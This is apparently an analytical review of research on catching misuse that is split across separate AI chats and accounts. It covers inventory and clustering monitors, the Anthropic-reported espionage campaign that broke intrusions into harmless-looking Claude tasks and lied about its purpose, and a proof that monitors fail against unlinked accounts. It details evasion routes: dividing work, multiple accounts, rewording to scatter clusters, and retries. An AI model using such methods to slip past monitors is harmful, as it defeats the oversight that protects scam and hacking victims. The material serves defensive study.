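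The success rates appear to be the average share of checklist points that the runs earned, although the paper mentions a 50% threshold for success. Averaging the published results for every checklist item gives 27.4%, which is also the mean of the three success rates. If the rates are averages of this kind, 37.4% does not mean that more than a third of the attacks produced a working kit or weapon.

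A model could also earn some points without producing anything. Two items on the phishing checklist required that the page and the email carry no label marking them as a demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced neither a page nor an email in any of its phishing runs, yet it earned each of these points 21.7% of the time, presumably because a missing page or email has no label.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, produced a login page in 81.7% of its phishing runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Isak and Dressman warn that they did too few runs to rank the models, but a gap that wide can't be due to chance.

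Spreading the tasks across separate chats did not noticeably help against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced a login page in 46.7% of its phishing runs across the three delivery methods, so this result doesn't show that either model is safe. A model may show no rise because it refuses the pieces wherever they appear, or because it already helps when it can see the whole plan. The researchers claim only that separate chats help an attacker against some models, and they consider that enough reason to monitor whole accounts.

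### Magnet against two other detectors

They next compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in all three. The per-session detector evaluated each chat on its own. The compressed-history detector, which they took from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judged them together.

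They ranked the detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision that finds one attack in ten has an F1 of 18%.

The paper calls the set balanced but doesn't give the number of attacks. A split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases reproduces all the published percentages. The last two columns below, and Magnet's precision, are calculated from that split.

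| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Both detectors that used history caught far more attacks than the one that didn't. Magnet caught only five more of the 168 attacks than the compressed history did, which could easily be chance, so this comparison is weak evidence that counting components works better than keeping suspicious messages.

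A second test favours Magnet more clearly. The researchers took 100 attacks and repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times, to see whether the copies would crowd out the other messages. The compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up its 20 places. Magnet's recall fell only from 73% to 66%.

In theory, the copies shouldn't have lowered Magnet's recall, because repeating a mark doesn't change the result of a logical OR. But a language model has to make the marks before the OR merges them, and if it overlooks a component in a long, repetitive session, that component never enters the inventory. Random variation may also explain some of the drop, since the compressed history's recall rose to 70% with five copies before it fell.

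Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 in their own benchmark because it depends on how common misuse is in the test, and misuse is rare on a real service. Magnet raised false alarms on six of 168 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If one user in a thousand were assembling an attack (an invented figure), then among a million users Magnet would catch 750 of the 1,000 attackers and flag nearly 36,000 harmless users. Its precision would be about 2% instead of 95.5%. Six false alarms are too few to estimate the rate well, but even a rate ten times lower would leave most flags wrong.

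The harmless cases also poorly represented the users most at risk of a false alarm. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the others were failed attacks. Counting failed attacks as harmless fits Magnet's design, because someone who asks for a phishing kit and gets nothing adds nothing to the inventory, but a provider would still want to know about that person.

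### The busy web developer

A freelance web developer might ask for a login page, a password-reset email and hosting in the same week, because any website with user accounts needs all three. These are the same components that triggered the flag in the example above.

Such requests are common. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products produce code or other technical work, and 7% of the work-related conversations produce an email draft.

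Because the inventory never shrinks, an honest user's risk of a false alarm can only grow. Suppose an attack needs three components, and each has a probability p of appearing in any one of a developer's sessions. If the components appear independently, the probability that the developer has all three after m sessions is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)³

If p is 2%, another invented figure, the probability is about 4% after 20 sessions, 65% after 100 and 95% after 200. Someone who uses an assistant every working day would reach 200 sessions within a year.

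Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks to see whether the extra traffic would hide the attacks, and found that the F1 scores of all three detectors held roughly steady. That test doesn't address the developer's problem, which is that harmless sessions alone can add up to something that looks like an attack.

One remedy would be to let old marks fade. *FinHarness* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that handle financial tasks, similarly lets the risk it accumulates during a session decay over time. Fading marks would help the developer, but they would also help patient attackers, such as those running romance scams, which can last for months.

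Narrower components seem more promising. Few developers need a copy of a particular bank's login page, so a mark for that would be much stronger evidence than a mark for login pages in general. It would also help to check whether the components belong together. A login page for a bakery, an email for a school and hosting instructions for a football club produce the same ones and zeros as three pieces aimed at one bank's customers. A reviewer would need the original output to tell them apart, so the provider would have to keep it.

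Glukhov and colleagues warned that a proper defence against decomposition would "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". A detector that only flags accounts for review would disrupt honest users less than one that blocks accounts, but checking 36,000 wrong flags would still require many reviewers.

### Why intent still matters

Azarafrooz takes nearly the opposite view, that the prompt is the best place to look for an attack. The attacker's goal shapes the prompt, and the prompt shapes everything the system does next. Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any, so in the notation of information theory

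I(goal; prompt) ≥ I(goal; output)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is sound, but it doesn't tell us how much the prompt reveals. The prompts of the operator who is courting the widow reveal very little. A provider also needs to know what an attacker already has, which is a separate question from what he wants.

Pramod and colleagues tested a version of this choice by having one monitor judge the combined intent of the requests and another judge the agent's own actions. Both could read the whole conversation. On decomposition attacks, the two performed almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.960 for intent and 0.952 for actions.

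On prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, the monitor that judged actions scored 0.985 and the one that judged intent scored 0.521, close to guessing. All the test conversations contained a malicious instruction, and the harmful ones differed only in that the agent obeyed it. In a scam, the malicious person is the user, so the decomposition result is more relevant, and it gives no reason to ignore intent.

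Ignoring a refused request would also discard useful evidence. The user who asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi described the plan in his request, but ChatGPT refused, so Magnet would have added nothing to his inventory.

Isak and Dressman propose also tracking intent, separately from what a user has obtained, so that a provider can combine the two signals and set a different threshold for each. A user who gives innocent reasons could still trigger a flag by collecting the components of an attack, and an openly malicious request could matter even if the user obtained nothing from it.

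OpenAI has made a similar change to its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5 to consider whether its answer would be safe, instead of classifying the user as innocent or malicious. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused the same question in slightly blunter words. Under the new approach, the model should still refuse anyone who states a clear aim to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. But this training evaluates one answer at a time, so it doesn't replace an inventory of what a user has obtained.

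Whether an assistant should help with the next request can depend on the request's purpose, even when the task is the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 sets of prompts across seven areas, including fraud. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Models that looked safe on average often gave an unsafe answer to at least one version in a set. An inventory can suggest that an account deserves a closer look, but the developer and the phisher may have identical inventories, and only the developer should get help with the next login page.

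### Romance scams leave little to count

Magnet would count very little from the operator's five requests, because none of them produced anything distinctive. Experts could add "affectionate message" to the list of components, but a large share of honest users would have obtained one too.

The OR also discards repetition, so one warm letter to a grieving friend produces the same single mark as 500 warm letters to 50 strangers. To detect one persona courting several people, Magnet would need a count or a component defined for that pattern.

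A fake trading platform would be a much better component to count, since a romance-baiting scam needs one and few honest users do. But scammers can buy one instead of asking an assistant to build it. A trafficking victim from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment site, with its source code, cost a little over 200 US dollars online. If the compound buys the site and uses ChatGPT only for conversation, Magnet can't add the most revealing component to any user's inventory.

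Magnet might have done better against the Poipet network, whose forged passports and fake trading screen are distinct products that an expert could list in advance. Magnet suits phishing kits for the same reason.

Someone still has to write the list, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already broken down. They compare it to signature-based antivirus detection, which is precise about known threats but doesn't by itself recognise new ones. For fraud, experts could start from the Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques of online financial fraud published by MITRE (2026), an American research organisation. They would still need to work out which of those techniques leave a trace in an assistant's answers.

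The method may be better suited to detecting victims than scammers. Isak and Dressman suggest adapting it to track a user's state over time, so that an assistant could notice a delusion or crisis deepening over several weeks. They haven't tested this and don't mention fraud, but the widow's chats could be more revealing than the operator's. Over a month she might mention a partner she has never met, a move to an encrypted app, a first investment and a fee to withdraw her money. She has no reason to hide any of it, and a false alarm would mean an unnecessary warning instead of a ban.

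The researchers list several other limits of their work on catching attackers. They studied only two kinds of harm, weighted every checklist item equally, and did not consider assistants with memory. They also sent each project to a single model family, although an attacker could send each piece to whichever model was least likely to refuse it.

Isak and Dressman's most important assumption is that the attacker uses one account. If one worker in a compound asks for the login page and another asks for the email, each worker's inventory has a single mark, and neither fills up. They suggest merging inventories by payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to multiply than accounts. A provider that has none of these links would have to look for connections between accounts in the requests.

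## Comparing requests across accounts: the clustering monitor

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers had spread an espionage campaign across many Claude accounts. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

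The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, which real firms do every day.

Anthropic's report gives only one short explanation of how the company noticed the attack, which is that its "sustained nature" triggered detection. The volume was certainly unusual. According to a shorter announcement from Anthropic, the group made thousands of requests at the attack's peak, often several per second. The announcement had at first wrongly given the rate as thousands per second.

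The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the transcript of a December 2025 hearing, contains a fuller account from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. He testified that Anthropic runs several automated detection systems, including classifiers for hacking and YARA rules, which are patterns analysts write to recognise known malicious material. One of these systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm, and people began investigating at once. They spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached, and banned accounts as they found them.

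Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, broken the attack into harmless-looking pieces, and deceived the model about its purpose. Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That might have caught this group on its first day, but it would also flag every honest security tester who uses Claude.

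The case has since become an example of how a provider can catch a campaign by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", a phrase from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's own description supports only the narrower claim that an automated system flagged some of the activity and people then connected the accounts. The company has not disclosed which system raised the alert, how many accounts there were, or what connected them. If a single session was suspicious enough to trigger the alert, ordinary monitoring found the campaign, and connecting the sessions only revealed its size.

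CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* describes outside experts' complaints about other gaps in Anthropic's report. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wanted to see prompts, failures and how often people had to intervene. Those details would also help anyone designing a monitor, because they would show how suspicious each request looked when it arrived.

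Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that a state group with its own private models would choose Claude unless it "did want to be seen". If she is right, this success is weak evidence that groups trying to stay hidden would also be detected. But Graham's testimony about the disguised traffic suggests that this group was trying to hide.

### How the clustering monitor works

Davis Brown, who also led the work on the suspicious-prompt buffer, and new co-authors built a monitor that automatically looks for connections between accounts during an attack. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. You can think of each list as a position on a map with far more than two dimensions. A cluster is a group of texts whose positions are close together, and its centroid is the average of those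 positions.

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1. A stateless monitor would stop here.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a position on the map.
3. The monitor compares that position with the centroid of every existing cluster and adds the request to the nearest one. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
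4. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.
5. If the evidence passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones, and either allows or refuses it. Otherwise the request goes straight through.

A request can reach the last step because its own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. It can also get there because of the company it keeps. For that, the k highest scores in the cluster must satisfy

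s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ

and each of the k scores must also exceed a minimum. The researchers set these limits using data that they kept out of the final test.

Suppose k is 3, θ is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3 (all invented figures). One account asks for a copy of a particular bank's login page, which scores 0.45. A second asks for an email about a locked account at that bank (0.42), and a third asks for a text message telling its customers to confirm their details (0.40). A monitor that refuses only requests above 0.8 would let all three through. Their scores add up to 1.27, which is above θ, so when a fourth account asks for something about the same bank, the language model reads the four requests together. Magnet would find one component in each account's inventory and flag none of the accounts.

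Under its instructions, the judging model should treat similar activity in several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one, and should not refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities. Its decision applies only to the newest request, so in this example the first three accounts already have what they asked for.

### Why it does not compare every pair

A monitor could find related requests by comparing each one with all the others, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the traffic. One of the researchers' test streams has 27,472 conversations, or about 377 million pairs. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude in aggregate, groups conversations periodically, but regrouping all of them before every answer would be far too slow.

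Comparing a new request with centroids takes much less work. If the same conversations formed 500 clusters (another invented figure), the monitor would make 500 comparisons instead of more than 27,000. Brown and colleagues give the cost of this routing as

d × M + M log M

up to a constant, where d is the length of each embedding and M is the number of clusters. The first term covers the comparisons and the second covers sorting the results. The expensive step, in which a language model reads several transcripts together, happens rarely.

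As a result, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with a standard monitor, which scores each conversation alone. This assumes the provider already uses a language model to score every request. The remaining 1% or so waited for the second judgement. Honest users whose requests are delayed are likely to be people such as security testers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

### What the monitor caught

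For the test, the researchers built a system of AI agents that splits hacking exercises across several accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as attacks carried out in one conversation.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 of the divided attacks in simulated traffic that had 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, as the judge.

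| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The clustering monitor did better throughout, and in the last two rows it raised half as many false alarms at the same recall. But the standard monitor did surprisingly well for a system that the researchers call "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse. It caught more than half of the campaigns at every setting, so most campaigns, like the sequences in DecomposedHarm, must have contained at least one piece that looked suspicious by itself.

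The false-positive rates are also too high for automatic refusals on a large service. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. If the errors were independent, someone who had 50 conversations would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal, but the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people. The harmless traffic came mainly from coding and web-browsing tasks, so it may have contained few honest security testers, who could be wrongly refused much more often.

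Brown and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage over a standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. In their table, the clustering monitor needed a false-positive rate of 4.30% to catch 85.0% of campaigns in the heavier traffic, but only about 3% to catch a similar share in the lighter traffic. The table doesn't show the narrowing directly, because its rows use different false-positive rates.

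One likely reason is that large clusters contain more suspicious-looking requests by chance. If one honest request in a thousand scores above the minimum, a cluster of 1,000 honest requests will contain about one such request, and a cluster of a million will contain about 1,000. In the larger cluster, the three highest scores would nearly always pass the threshold, even without an attacker. The provider could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more campaigns.

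### Time to detection

Recall counts a campaign as caught even if the monitor catches it only at the last step, so Brown and colleagues also measure time to detection, the number of steps the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. The time is zero if the monitor refuses the first harmful step.

In the heavier traffic, the clustering monitor took 25.4 steps to detect an attack, with 85.0% recall, while the standard monitor took 37.2 steps, with 68.3% recall. These detection times appear to describe slow cases, not the average. The claim that clustering catches attacks about 30% earlier is based on the difference between them.

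The measure mixes speed with recall, because it counts a missed campaign as if detection took the campaign's full length. Suppose ten campaigns last 40 steps each. A monitor that catches five of them after 10 steps and misses the rest has an average time of 25 steps. One that catches eight after 10 steps has an average of 16, which is 36% lower, although it caught no campaign any sooner. Some of the reported 30% reduction may likewise come from catching more campaigns. To know how quickly its monitor works, a provider would need separate times for the campaigns it caught.

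Measures of detection speed also depend on when counting starts and what is counted. Anthropic's two weeks began with the first offensive activity it could confirm, and a group that sends several requests a second can do a great deal in that time. In a romance scam, 25 steps might be an afternoon of messages to a dozen people or a month of letters to one person. Counting the messages a network gets help with before the provider stops it would come closer to measuring the harm. That count should start with the network's first account. Otherwise, banning the fiftieth account within an hour would look fast even if the other 49 had been active for months.

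### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names and exposed two faults. Changes in wording could scatter one campaign over neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous requests could linger in a cluster and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor draw on several related clusters at once, removed duplicates, and ranked the stored requests by suspicion. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

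The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who found a promising one kept trying variants of it, even after changing accounts. The monitor flagged such requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while a longer history within a single conversation helped only up to a point. This repetition is the best reason to think that clustering might work against scammers, who also reuse methods that work.

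### What might carry over to fraud

Brown and colleagues tested only hacking, so any conclusion about fraud is an inference from how the monitor works.

The clustering monitor would probably not link the requests the operator made while courting the widow. It would group his greeting with other greetings, his warm letter with condolences, and his question about deposits with beginners' questions about investing. Each cluster would also contain requests from thousands of honest users. The parts of a hacking attack tend to involve the same target and its files, but the stages of a romance scam involve different topics.

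Clustering is better suited to finding many workers who do the same thing. Staff at a scam compound who work from one playbook may paste in chats with the same persona and backstory, such as a dead wife and an uncle who knows about gold. The dating-app studio that ran more than 4,700 personas on Claude is an extreme case. Anthropic found that the studio instructed its personas to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, deflect requests for video calls and never admit to being automated. The studio spread its traffic over many throwaway organisations, but its roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks were written under such similar instructions that they should lie very close together on the map.

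The monitor could find that cluster and still not flag it. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, so each request might score only 0.05. The monitor adds up the few highest scores and requires each to exceed a minimum, so even a million requests at 0.05 would never reach the judging model. That rule keeps people who translate love letters from being flagged, but it would also let the studio go undetected. A fraud monitor would need a score that rises with repetition, for instance when one persona declares its love to 40 people.

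Honest people also make similar requests. A charity sends similar thank-you letters to hundreds of donors, and students on one course ask for help with the same essay. The sign of a scam is a combination of features, such as a supposedly private love story that recurs word for word in unconnected accounts.

Clustering is more promising for detecting handovers between workers. If the worker who courted a victim and the colleague who collects the money both paste in the same dialogue, their requests should have similar embeddings even though the accounts differ. A model that reads the two requests together could then connect the courtship with the deposit.

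Embeddings may be too imprecise to tell one campaign from another, because they capture general meaning. Two love letters can have similar embeddings whether or not they come from the same invented engineer persona. An exact search for a rare name, a payment address or a sentence from a known script would separate them better. YARA rules already match known malicious material in a similar way, but someone has to find the first example before writing a rule.

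A woman who pastes in her suitor's messages and asks whether he is genuine may be placed in the same cluster as the worker who wrote them, because most of the text is identical. The judging model would have to tell the two apart. Her question is also valuable evidence that the script is probably a scam, and could raise suspicion of an account that asks for help polishing the next message.

Phishing would be easier to detect this way. In a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, an Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 separate organisations to build malware and fake login pages, presenting the work as ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the operator divided the work among smaller sessions. The delivery pages used recurring themes, including an invented Persian-language news brand. A shared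 brand could help the monitor cluster scattered requests, although Anthropic doesn't report using clustering in this case.

For fraud, sending a suspicious cluster to investigators would be safer than refusing requests automatically. A refusal based on a cluster depends partly on other users' requests, which an honest user cannot see or dispute. Investigators can check whether the law firm or the fiancé exists before they ban anyone.

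Clustering depends on accounts repeating something the provider can observe. Without such traces, similar requests may come from one network or from many unrelated people. Sun and colleagues adapted the clustering design for that situation and tested ten policies, but none stopped the attacks without blocking too many honest requests.

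## When accounts cannot be linked: a proof and its test

Suppose three new accounts use an assistant on the same afternoon. One asks for a login page, a second for a password-reset email, and a third for help putting a website online. They may belong to a gang that will combine the answers into a phishing kit, or to three strangers who are each building a website. The wording, times and account details could be the same either way, because the gang combines the answers somewhere the provider can't see.

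Sun and colleagues build their proof on two such worlds with identical logs. When the first request arrives, a monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The logs therefore still match when the second request arrives, and the same reasoning applies to every later request. (If the monitor makes some choices at random, the proof uses the same random draws in both worlds.) If the monitor allows all three requests, it helps three honest people in the first world but completes a phishing kit in the second. If it blocks one of them, it stops the kit in the second world but turns away an honest web developer in the first.

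A more capable monitor has the same problem, because summaries, embeddings, suspicion scores and drafts of the assistant's answers all derive from the log. They can't distinguish two situations with identical logs. TurnGate reads the assistant's proposed answer, which shows what information the user would get but not who will share it.

This part of the argument shows only that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts mention the same bank within an hour, a gang is the more likely explanation, and a monitor can act on that. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, timing and similar wording can provide such hints. To calculate the burden a defence imposes, they need the stronger assumption that the log contains no useful hints.

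### The cost of blocking one piece

The theorem assumes the defender can read every request anyone has made, knows exactly which accounts the provider can link, and has unlimited computing power. The defender can also identify without error which piece of which harmful task each request would provide, and the only thing it does not know is who combines the answers.

The result depends on four main assumptions:

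- The attacker asks for each piece once and gives up if the monitor blocks it.
- The attacker can't complete a task without every piece on its list.
- Each honest request matches only one piece of one task.
- Among all the requests for a piece, the attacker's is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the log contains.

Under these assumptions, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

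max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of honest requests the monitor blocks, and D is the smallest number it would have to block to stop every task. The success rate is for the task the monitor stops least often.

Because the attacker needs every piece of a task, the monitor has to deny only one. To block the fewest honest users, it denies the piece that the fewest of them want. But the monitor can't tell the attacker's request for that piece from an honest one, so it has to block everyone who asks for it. D is the number of honest users blocked this way, summed over all the tasks.

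Suppose there are two tasks. The least popular piece of one has 10 honest requests and the least popular piece of the other has 20, so D is 30. If the provider will accept only 15 wrongful blocks on average, the monitor can toss a coin once for the whole campaign. If it lands heads, the monitor blocks both pieces for everyone, and otherwise it blocks nothing. The attacker then succeeds half the time, which matches the formula. Tossing a separate coin for each task would wrongly block the same number of requests on average, but an attacker who needed only one of the tasks would succeed three times in four.

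No other policy can do better than the formula. A monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request for a piece from matching honest requests, so if it blocks the attacker's request with some probability, it must on average block each matching honest request with the same probability.

Sun and colleagues applied the theorem to a dataset of 91 harmful tasks with 365 pieces and 11,393 matched benign requests. The least popular pieces account for D = 1,998 of these requests, so full protection blocks 17.54% of them. Halving the attacker's chance of success requires blocking half as many, or 8.77%. A provider willing to wrongly block only 1%, about 114 requests, would still leave the attacker with a 94% chance of success.

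The monitor could instead use its budget on the tasks it can stop with the fewest blocked requests. It could then stop half the tasks outright by blocking 5.76% of the matched requests. But the other half would be unprotected, and an attacker who can choose between tasks would choose one of those.

The 17.54% figure is specific to this dataset and could be very different on a real service. The tasks have about four pieces each, so if honest users wanted every piece equally often, denying one piece per task would block about a quarter of the matched requests. When demand is uneven, the provider can block fewer honest requests by denying the piece they involve least. If a plan needs something that almost no honest person wants, such as the forged passports in the Poipet case, the provider can stop it while refusing almost no honest users. Honest developers ask for every piece of the phishing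 kit, so denying any of them would block legitimate work.

The percentage also leaves out ordinary traffic. In one of the researchers' simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of all honest requests, so a monitor that blocked a quarter of the matched requests would block less than 0.02% of honest traffic. Sun and colleagues warn that the smaller figure makes a heavy burden on users look light. The warning is fair, because the whole burden would fall on the same few groups. A provider still needs both figures, since the smaller one shows how many people the defence affects.

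### Regular users and repeated attempts

A monitor can stop attacks while blocking far fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. Suppose the honest requests for login pages all come from a web agency that has used the service for years, while the attacker's request comes from a new account. The monitor can block the first request from any unfamiliar account and allow requests from familiar accounts. The agency has one request blocked when it first joins and none after that.

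If every piece in the dataset had such a regular group of honest users, this rule would stop every attack while wrongly blocking about 0.80% of matched requests (91 of 11,393, or one per task). If every honest user were new, the share wrongly blocked would return to 17.54%.

Real services probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues sampled 800 random ways of grouping the honest requests and allowed the monitor to block 1% of those requests. The attacker's median success rate was 80%, so having a modest number of regular users doesn't provide most of the benefit. The rule also places its whole burden on newcomers, including those with innocent requests.

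Retries weaken even the best case. If the provider accepts wrongful blocks on 1% of matched requests, the attacker's success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The formula for this is

1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))

where β is the share of honest requests that the monitor may block, R is the number of attempts, and d is the share it would have to block for full protection if everyone had one attempt. Here β is 1% and d is 0.80%.

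The monitor now has to block a piece every time the attacker asks for it. Honest users also ask again after a block, so fully refusing one of them can take sixteen blocks. The formula implies that full protection would require blocking about 1.6% of matched requests with two attempts and about 11% with sixteen, both above the 1% limit.

The rise to 92% therefore depends partly on what the provider counts. Sun and colleagues also give a formula that counts each honest user once, and only if the monitor blocks all of that user's attempts. Under that measure, the success rate doesn't rise with the number of attempts. In the best case, a provider willing to block every attempt by 0.80% of these honest users could still stop every attack. It is reasonable to count people as well as requests, because sixteen refusals in a row, though annoying, deny one person one piece of help.

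Under either measure, the attacker learns from each decision whether a request got through, but the provider doesn't learn whether a block stopped a criminal or a customer. In simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from these decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

### The test of ten policies

The theorem describes an ideal monitor, so Sun and colleagues also tested how close real ones come to it. They began with 500 invented programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose, and ran the code only in a local sandbox. To qualify, a task had to meet three conditions:

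- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- The attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone.
- A guarded service supplied every piece when asked for them one at a time, and the pieces worked together.

Of these tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. The researchers created the matched requests by having models rewrite each of the attacker's requests for an innocent setting. They kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the original. They also rotated which request in each matched set counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising writing style.

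Most of the 91 tasks went to training and tuning, which left 21 for the main test. An admissible monitor could block at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests from real ChatGPT conversations. The ten policies included one with no defence and one with information that no real provider has.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
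|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a filter for single requests | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor, adapted | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Language model with descriptions of known tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Written record of capabilities requested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
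| Inventory of known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Inventory with perfect recognition, shared by all accounts | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The adapted sequential monitor was the best deployable method that stayed within both limits, but it let 97.64% of attacks succeed. Three other deployable methods let fewer attacks succeed, but they blocked too many matched requests and still stopped only about one attack in 18. Another three blocked nothing, because tuning them to stay within the limits had effectively disabled them. One of these was the clustering monitor, which had caught about two-thirds of campaigns in Brown and colleagues' test with heavy traffic.

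The monitor in the last row resembles Magnet with no recognition errors. With one inventory for the whole service, it stops every attack, but it also combines requests from unrelated users and treats them as one attacker's. With a separate inventory for each account, it blocks no honest users but misses every attack, because no single account collects all the pieces. Sun and colleagues also calculated that a monitor that knew who combined the answers would stop every attack without wrongly blocking anyone.

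The shared inventory blocks more than the theorem's 17.54% partly because it has to decide on each request before later ones arrive. For the requests in the main test, a monitor that could look ahead would have needed to block about 17% instead of 22%.

Five of the eight deployable monitors identified what a request was for well enough to separate the attacker's requests from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. None of the eight could reliably separate the attacker's requests from matched ones.

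The researchers then tested the monitors on 11 unseen families of tasks. The adapted sequential monitor cut attack success to 2.54%, but only by blocking 64.73% of matched requests. Better tuning would not have fixed this, because even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the lowest attack success within the 1% limit was 96.29%.

The benchmark can detect a defence that works. In a control experiment that left a learnable difference between attacks and honest requests, the inventory of known pieces stopped every attack within the limits. But when the researchers allowed one retry, nearly 99% of attacks succeeded.

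The test has a serious weakness, though. Four of the methods relied on a small, two-billion-parameter language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests were typically more than 6,000 characters long and opened with background, so the model almost never reached the request itself. Sun and colleagues found the problem, removed the background and scored the requests again. The monitors still couldn't separate attacks from matched requests, but the researchers didn't repeat the full test. The poor results for these four methods are therefore weak evidence about a current model that reads each request in full. The proof is stronger evidence, because under its assumptions better reading doesn't help.

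### TwinGate and anonymous traffic

Four months earlier, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported much better results against split-up attacks in fully anonymous traffic. Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers, so the later one tests his own system.

TwinGate compares each new request with stored requests from all users, ignoring accounts. It maps requests with two embedding models. The first is an ordinary model that places requests by topic. The researchers trained the second to place the pieces of one harmful plan close together, even when their topics differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them. If a new request is almost a repeat of an old one on the first map, TwinGate copies its decision on the old one. Otherwise, it blocks the request if it lies very close to any earlier one on the second map.

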